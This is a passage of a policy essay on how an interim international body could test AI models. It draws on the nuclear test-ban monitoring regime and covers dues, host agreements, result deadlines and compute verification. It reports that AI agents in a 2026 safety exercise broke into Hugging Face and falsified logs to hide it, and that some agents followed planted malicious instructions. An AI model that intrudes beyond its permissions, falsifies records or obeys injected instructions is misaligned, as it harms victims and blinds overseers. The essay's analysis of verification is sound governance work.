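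| Results, incidents and records | CAISI publishes some evaluations. Agreed to the incident channel | Agreed to the incident channel | Whether anyone has used the channel, and full records of computing use |
| Say over methods | Member of the testing network. Voted against the UN panel | Outside the network. Voted for the UN panel and founded WAICO | Positions taken in closed meetings |

The United States contributes mainly through its companies and least through the UN. China has contributed votes and new institutions, but no documented access to unreleased models. It has acted similarly in the test-ban system, supporting the treaty in UN resolutions but leaving finished monitoring stations uncertified.

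Anyone with enough computing power can download the Chinese models with published weights and test them as thoroughly as they like. CAISI did this in September 2025, when it compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The most advanced American models are mostly closed, so a Chinese institute could not test most of them as thoroughly without the companies' consent.

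Beijing should not be credited with hosting because DeepSeek publishes its weights. DeepSeek does so for its own commercial and scientific reasons, and can stop with its next model. Publication also comes after the developer has decided to release the model, which is too late for a test meant to inform that decision. The published version may not be the most capable one the developer has.

The table has larger gaps than the CTBTO's published lists, where outsiders can at least see that a payment or a station is missing. Nobody publishes a list of the models that evaluators should have seen, so outsiders learn of a refused request only if one of the two sides reveals it.

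### How checking a model differs from detecting an explosion

No government can keep the seismic waves from a large explosion inside its borders, but most evidence about an AI model stays on the developer's computers. That evidence includes the weights, training data, internal test results and logs of what the model did. A developer can train a dangerous model, test it and delete it without causing any effects abroad.

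AI systems sometimes cause harm that others notice. According to reports relayed by VOA, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI stated in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

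The victim could therefore see the intrusion, but the developer held much of the evidence about its cause. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had to decide during those days whether the United States was attacking China. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by The Straits Times, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. An American explanation would rest largely on records that China could not check.

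Withholding is harder to interpret in AI testing than in the test-ban system, where the host government controls its stations. The US government does not own OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and under the present voluntary agreements it cannot promise a foreign evaluator access to them. A company may refuse access because of trade secrets, security worries or a tight release date, rather than American policy. A government could also privately tell a company to refuse, then present the refusal as the company's own decision.

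Beijing has more formal control over releases. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. But the authorities do not routinely share the results with foreign governments, and the rules do not cover models that companies use only internally.

Test results also lose their value faster than seismic recordings, which analysts can still use for comparison decades later. The school mathematics questions in the network's first joint test date from 2021, and the reading questions from 2018, so by 2024 strong models could answer most of them. Even a demanding test measures only the version of a model that evaluators saw, with the instructions and tools they gave it. The developer may later train the model further, or someone may connect it to software that lets it do much more,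 so a pass is weak evidence about the system on sale months later.

Radioactive xenon decays whether or not anyone samples it, but a developer can let evaluators test an exact version of an AI model years later, much as a monitoring station can backfill its data. This works only if the developer has kept that version's weights and logs, and if evaluators can confirm that they have received the right ones.

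The most basic difference between nuclear monitoring and joint AI testing is that AI testing has no agreed violation to look for. Once governments agree that a nuclear explosion took place, they need not debate whether the test-ban treaty allows it. The United States and China have not agreed to forbid any kind of model or training run. If an evaluator found that a model could help a user break into computer networks, that would not be a violation, because no rule sets a limit. The two governments could agree on the result and still disagree about whether it mattered. Their understanding on military decisions comes closest to a shared prohibition, but it covers how armed forces use AI, which a test of the model cannot reveal.

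Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, joint testing will for some time give governments information to interpret rather than findings on treaty compliance.

### What outsiders could observe without a host's help

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking compliance with a hypothetical AI agreement by how much each depends on the state under suspicion. Remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no permission from that state. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need its consent. Tracking the location of chips, or having chips report on their own use, requires rules about the hardware.

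The methods in the table below do not require permission from the state under suspicion. The methods for published models and paid services require only what the developer already offers to the public.

| What an outsider can observe | What it can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, cooling equipment and power supply | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how much computing it could do | Whether it is training a model, serving customers or doing something else |
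| Chip sales and customs records | A rough national stock of advanced chips | Smuggled or rented chips, and where each chip is |
| Published model weights | What that model can do, under almost any test | More capable models that the developer keeps private |
| A model offered as a paid service | How it answers, with the developer's safeguards switched on | Its behaviour without safeguards, and its internal workings |
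| Attacks and other damage | That something harmful happened | Often, which system caused it and whether anyone intended it |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Sometimes, what happened inside a developer | How reliable the account is, unless others can see the evidence |

A rough calculation shows how much a power reading could reveal. Suppose a data centre draws 140 megawatts and uses Nvidia H100 chips, a type released in 2022. With its share of servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the site could hold about 100,000 of them. A chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in training. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site could perform:

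100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about three times the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model under California's law. Outsiders could therefore tell that the site could handle a training run above the threshold, but not whether one had taken place, because the same chips running at the same power could be used to answer customers' questions. The estimate also depends on the hardware, since newer chips do several times as much computing per unit of electricity.

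Smaller projects are much harder to detect. A training run with 1% of that computing would need about 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts for the same 90 days, and inside a large commercial data centre it would be indistinguishable from other work. Such small runs matter because a developer can substantially change what an existing model does with far less computing than training it from scratch required. Large data centres are like explosions well above the IMS's threshold, while later changes to a model are closer to a small blast in a cavity.

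A treaty might set limits far below anything visible from outside. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. By the figures above, such a cluster draws about 22 kilowatts, no more than a small business might use. MIRI wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, so its threshold is stricter than most governments would consider, but a looser rule on later changes to models would run into the same difficulty.

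Most of the literature concludes that a state would have to let verifiers in. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but argued that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. That substitute depends on governments being willing to open their sites.

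RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent verification approaches for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes. If one approach failed, another might still catch a violation. However, many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat, and a host would have to install them and not tamper with them.

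*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify a range of agreements on large-scale AI if they invested seriously in the necessary research. The main obstacle it addresses is secrecy, since a state will not accept checks that expose its companies' models or its military work to a rival. Secrecy is a more serious problem here than it was for the IMS, because an inspector with full access to a data centre could learn how to copy its most valuable product.

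## Setting terms for an interim AI body whose main members are not bound

An interim AI body would be an international organisation that tests AI systems, or checks commitments about them, before any treaty is in force. Its designers would have to assume that the United States and China might join, pay and host testing sites without accepting any limits, much as they do with the test-ban monitoring body in Vienna.

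Most published proposals describe the institution that would exist after states agreed on a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. The most detailed proposal, the draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, sets out a six-stage plan. The United States and China would first exchange information and try out verification methods, and set up a formal agreement only at the fourth stage.

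The nearest proposal to an interim body is in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a National University of Singapore article, which proposes that a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies start an agency without waiting for a universal treaty. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* surveys other proposals, which would extend existing organisations instead. These plans offer little guidance on how to handle a member that underpays or a site that stops reporting, so a designer has to infer most of the rules from what members of the test-ban body in Vienna did.

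Suppose an interim body has a budget of $100 million. Member A owes 22% and Member B 20%, close to the American and Chinese shares of the test-ban budget, and the other members owe 58%. The body has ten testing sites, with two in A, two in B and six elsewhere. Each site is a secure room at a developer's office or data centre where the body's evaluators can test models before release. The CTBTO spends about 80% of its budget on verification. If the body spent the same share on testing, it would have $80 million for testing, or $8 million per site including analysis at headquarters, and $20 million for administration.

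### Who may join, and by what act

At the test-ban body in Vienna, a state gets a seat, a vote and the data just by signing the treaty. An interim AI body could also let states join by signing, but require more of them for further rights. A state that signed would get a seat and summaries of test results. One that paid would get a vote, and one that opened a site would see detailed results from other members' sites. Countries without AI developers have no site to open, so they would need another way to qualify for the detailed results, such as lending staff.

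Deciding whether to wait for the United States and China is harder. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. According to The Indian Express's *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, the supporters included Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China or India. Waiting for everyone could take a very long time. A speaker in Geneva, quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible".

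Without A and B, the body in the example would have $58 million and six sites. After administrative costs, it could afford to run fewer than five of them, so the other members would have to pay about 17% more to keep all six open. They could manage that, but the body would have no access to unreleased models in A and B, the two countries that matter most. A coalition that started without them would therefore mainly be preparing for them to join.

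Published drafts differ on how much power to offer those two. Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council of only the United States and China, which would decide by consensus and could amend the agreement for everyone else. *Article III*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. If its members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority decides.

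A veto might attract A and B, but either could then block any decision about its own conduct. The test-ban commission's two-thirds rule seems a better starting point, since neither the United States nor China has left over it. The clearest sign that the entry terms are too lenient would be membership growing while the number of hosts stays the same.

### Should the treaty's start depend on named states?

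The test-ban treaty is not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The reason for requiring them all also applies to AI, since no state wants to stop while a rival continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

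This argument applies to limits on AI development but not to testing. Evaluators can learn something useful from testing a model in France even if China has not ratified the treaty. A treaty could therefore have two starting dates. The duties to pay, report and admit evaluators could begin once, say, 20 states had ratified, and any limits on development could begin once A and B had also ratified.

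The treaty should also allow the limits to take effect if A or B never ratifies. For example, after five years the states that had ratified could vote, by a three-quarters majority, to bring the limits into force among themselves. The test-ban treaty has no such clause. Some states would hesitate to ratify a treaty that might bind them but not their rivals. If A and B each gave the other as the reason for waiting, year after year, that would show that the conditions for entry into force were too strict.

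### Dues, reserves and the price of not paying

The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would base dues on the UN scale, as the test-ban treaty organization in Vienna does, with a floor and a ceiling. Scher and colleagues would charge only the members of the Executive Council. If A and B were the only payers and their dues kept the same ratio, A would owe about 52% of the budget, and the body would lose that income if A defaulted. Charging many states is safer, even if most of them pay little.

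The body would have $78 million left if only A stopped paying and $80 million if only B did. In either case, the ten sites could stay open for a while, but the body could afford only seven for the full year without cutting its administration. Closing the two sites in the defaulting state would be a poor way to save money, because they may be the ones other members need most.

A reserve would cover missed dues for a time, but the CTBTO's founding resolution doesn't provide for one. The body would need $22 million to cover a full year's default by A. Collecting this over five years would add $4.4 million to annual dues, of which A would owe just under $1 million. Covering both A and B would take $42 million, or $8.4 million a year. The smaller reserve is probably enough, since the United States has more often paid the CTBTO late or in part than not paid. If A's default outlasted the reserve,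 the other members would have to pay about 28% more or accept fewer tests.

Another possibility is to cap every member's dues at 10% of the budget. The body would then lose at most $10 million if any one member defaulted, but the other members would have to pay $80 million a year instead of $58 million. That 38% increase is a lot to pay for protection against a default that might never happen.

The body also needs a penalty that a defaulter would notice. Losing its vote did little to make the United States pay, because it still received the data. An AI body could withhold detailed results from a member whose bill was 180 days overdue. That would give a member that wanted to know about its rival's models a reason to pay. The member might retaliate by closing its own sites, so the body should use this penalty only for large debts and should still pass on urgent warnings. It should also publish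 how much each member owes, which the Vienna lists leave out. A debt is a sign of failure if it grows for two years, but usually not if it is only a few months late.

### What a host signs before evaluators arrive

A facility agreement did not keep Russia's stations transmitting in 2019, but having signed one makes it harder for a host to argue that sending data is voluntary. For AI, both the government and the developer would usually have to sign, because the developer owns the model.

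The agreement has to cover export licences as well as entry to the building. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, and the company disabled both. Most of an international body's evaluators would be foreign nationals, so a host could let them in and still stop the test by refusing an export licence. The host should therefore grant the licence in the agreement itself.

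The developer should promise to supply models a fixed number of days before release, provide enough computing power for the tests and, for at least two years, keep the exact version that was tested. In return, it will want protection for its secrets. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine training code and data under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and would forbid them from removing storage devices. An interim body could adopt similar rules, but its evaluators must be able to take the test results with them.

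Insisting on an agreement before spending any money could cause long delays. Israel took almost ten years to bring its agreement with the test-ban organization in Vienna into force. A short standard text that governments can approve without their legislatures would take effect sooner, but a later government could cancel it more easily. The body should worry if an agreement is still not in force a year after signature, or if evaluators have run no tests six months after equipping a site.

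Now suppose A pays in full but closes its two sites. The body still has $100 million but only eight sites. If the agreement lets it stop paying for a closed site after 30 days, it saves up to $16 million a year. If B closes its sites too, six remain and the saving doubles. The body would have more money left over but know less about the models its members were most worried about. It could spend some of the savings on testing published models and paid online services, but that would not replace access to unreleased models.

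### Giving the duty to send data a start date

The test-ban treaty's general duty to send data begins when the treaty enters into force, which may never happen. An interim AI body should start this duty on a date that the host cannot postpone alone, such as ninety days after the host agreement takes effect. If the duty began only after a successful first test, a host could delay it by never letting the test succeed, as some governments may have done with their finished but uncertified monitoring stations.

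The duty can start narrow. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention for AI that has a wide scope but sets specific obligations only where states already agree. The United States and China have agreed in principle to tell each other about AI incidents, so reporting incidents is a more realistic first duty than sharing the full results of every test. States could add test results later without renegotiating the whole arrangement, but there is a risk that they never will.

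Late results are the hardest failure to notice. Suppose each site runs ten tests a year and must send the results within 30 days, but A and B take 120 days. The body still has all its money and all ten sites, yet 40 of the 100 results arrive 90 days late. About ten are overdue at any time (40 × 90 ÷ 365). If developers release their models 60 days after testing, other members learn about a problem found in these late tests 60 days after the public starts using the model. An annual report that counted only whether results eventually arrived could still show that 100% of them did.

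The evaluators could prevent some of this by giving the body an encrypted copy of the results on the day of the test. The host would hold the key until the deadline, after which the body could open the copy itself. Hosts will dislike this because they lose the power to delay. If they refuse, the evaluators could send only a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This would reveal tampering but would not prevent delays.

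The table compares these safeguards. It assumes that a separate team for testing public models costs as much as one site, and that two record-keepers earn $130,000 each.

| Safeguard | A stops paying | A pays but closes its sites | A and B send results late | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of $22 million | Covers one year | No help | No help | $4.4 million a year for five years |
| Withholding detailed results | Gives A a reason to pay | Gives A a reason to reopen its sites | Works only if both want the results more than the delay | Little money, but A or B may leave |
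| No payment for closed sites | No help | Saves up to $16 million a year | No help | Hosts may ask for something in return |
| Team for published models and paid services | No help | Replaces some tests after release | May find a problem before the late result arrives | $8 million a year |
| Encrypted copies and a public log of deadlines | No help | Preserves results from before the closure | Exposes the delay and may end it | $260,000 a year, plus resistance from hosts |

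None of them helps much in all three cases. A large reserve would be a poor use of money if the more likely problem is a member that pays its dues to look cooperative.

### Who may see the results

Every signatory of the test-ban treaty can receive the same data, so a small country can check a large one's claims. Full openness about AI tests would be risky, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer network could help someone repeat the attack.

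Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition's technical staff would test the models. Other parties could learn which tests had taken place and might receive a summary. A separate article requires the staff to give the United States and China everything they collect. This would reassure the two rivals, but every other country would depend on summaries.

A compromise would be to publish the date of each test and whether the host allowed, delayed or refused it. All members would get a summary of the findings, and a few cleared experts from several countries could read the details. At least some of those experts should come from outside A and B, so that someone independent can check a claim by either. If governments start to justify accusations with results that only they have seen, the body will have the same problem as in the Lop Nur dispute.

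### Who may call a gap deliberate

The secretariat in Vienna has little incentive to accuse host states, because it needs them to turn silent stations back on. Other governments may also be reluctant to accuse them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. They argue that states tend not to request a formal inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. For a future AI treaty, they recommend that unusual patterns in computing use trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

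An interim body could apply the same idea to missing results. Its staff would record every missed deadline, and a preset number of misses would start an inquiry. An independent panel would then apply the tests that work for monitoring stations, which cover timing, simultaneous failures and explanations. Only the panel could call a gap deliberate. The host could reply in public but could not block the finding.

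The trigger for an inquiry shouldn't be too sensitive. If ordinary faults delay 12% of results, a rate similar to the data losses of primary seismic stations, an inquiry after every missed deadline would mean about 12 false alarms a year. Requiring two misses in a row at the same site would reduce this to about one, provided the faults are unrelated, but it would also slow the response to a host that hides a single important result. If after several years the panel has never called a gap deliberate, its members may be as dependent on the hosts as the staff are.

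### What happens after a disputed finding

Published draft AI agreements would allow the kind of inspection nobody could demand over Lop Nur, but their voting rules are very different. In the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a majority of the council can approve an inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to grant access.

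Their timetable for answering questions would suit an interim body better. A government would have to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The body could set these deadlines without the power to punish, and all members would see if a government missed one.

After that, the best step is usually to repeat the test. A second team, from countries other than the host and the accuser, could run it on the preserved version of the model. AI testing has an advantage here because seismologists can't repeat an explosion, but only if the developer has kept the right version. The team should also vary the test, since the original may have been badly designed. If the two teams still disagree after 90 days, the body should publish both conclusions.

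An interim body should leave enforcement to governments. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which summarises a proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty, suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections while states remain responsible for enforcement, including pausing a model's development. Scher and colleagues go much further and would permit military action against dangerous AI projects as a last resort. Whatever its merits in a final treaty, such a provision would be harmful in an interim body, because a government that thought a bad test result might be used to justify an attack would have a strong reason to keep evaluators out.

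### When the body ends or faces review

Unlike the test-ban commission, an AI body could have a fixed term. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 1991 START nuclear treaty, which was limited to 15 years, could be extended by five years and allowed parties to withdraw with six months' notice. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration, with a review every three years and 12 months' notice of withdrawal.

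For an interim body, a five-year term that members can renew by a two-thirds vote seems reasonable. If renewal needed consensus, A or B could close the body by objecting. Before the vote, members should see how many sites are open, how many results arrived on time and what each state still owes. A short term may deter good evaluators, because the body could soon close. The $22 million reserve would also be complete only as the first term ended, so members might have to pay for it in the first two years instead, at $11 million a year.

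Testing methods need more frequent review than the body itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A technical committee should be able to replace an outdated test within weeks, because the body learns little from a test that every leading model passes easily.

### The case against building it

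The strongest objection to an interim body is that it would make states that accept no limits look legitimate. A government could cite its seat, its dues and its visiting evaluators as proof that it was acting responsibly, while its companies built whatever they liked. Developers could advertise a test as if it were an approval. Politicians who might have pushed for real limits could decide that the problem was already being dealt with.

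This objection is more serious for AI than for nuclear testing, because the United States and China have at least signed a ban on nuclear explosions, while there is no agreed AI ban for an interim body to support. Persuasion's article does not discuss such a body, but it argues that testing models before release is far too weak a response to the danger and that only a prohibition on superintelligence would be enough. Someone with that view might reasonably see an interim body as a distraction.

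States cannot verify a future limit without methods and trained people, and both take years to develop. Under its 1996 founding resolution, the test-ban commission was to take over technical trials that a group of scientific experts had already begun in Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the non-proliferation treaty gave it much of its present work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that checking rules on very large AI training runs would mostly involve problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. But that depends on preparation, especially building verification features into the chips.

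Agreeing on limits first does not ensure that verification will follow. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 187 parties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that the convention still has no formal way to verify compliance, although a group of experts began to examine possible measures in 1991. The test-ban signatories, by contrast, are already monitored even though the treaty does not yet bind them.

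Recruitment would also take time and a lot of money. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At the top of the inspectors' range, 100 evaluators would cost the body in the example $13 million a year. At the bottom of the engineers' range, they would cost $50 million. The $37 million difference is more than either A or B pays in dues. The body would probably have to borrow some experts from national institutes and companies, with rules against testing their own employer's models.

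The reply has two weaknesses. The first is that particular tests go out of date quickly, so years of preparation may produce less of lasting value than they did in seismology. Skills such as handling secret data, securing a test site and confirming that a model is the right version should last longer. The second is that existing institutes can already develop methods together without a new organisation that gives A and B a more prestigious seat.

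Which of the two arguments is right therefore depends on whether the body gets access that national institutes could not get without it. The best evidence of such access would be evaluators from several countries testing unreleased models in both A and B within about two years. If they were still testing only published models by then, the critics would be largely right, and members should move the work to the existing network and close the body.

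Access alone would not fully answer the objection about legitimacy. Legitimacy would also depend on whether A and B cited their membership as a reason to refuse limits, or their negotiators used the body's methods to draft those limits. The body can reduce the risk of misuse by forbidding developers to advertise its tests as approval and by publishing every refusal. On those terms, and with a five-year limit, a small trial seems worthwhile. An open-ended body that gave A and B full rights just for signing would probably improve their reputations more than it improved safety.
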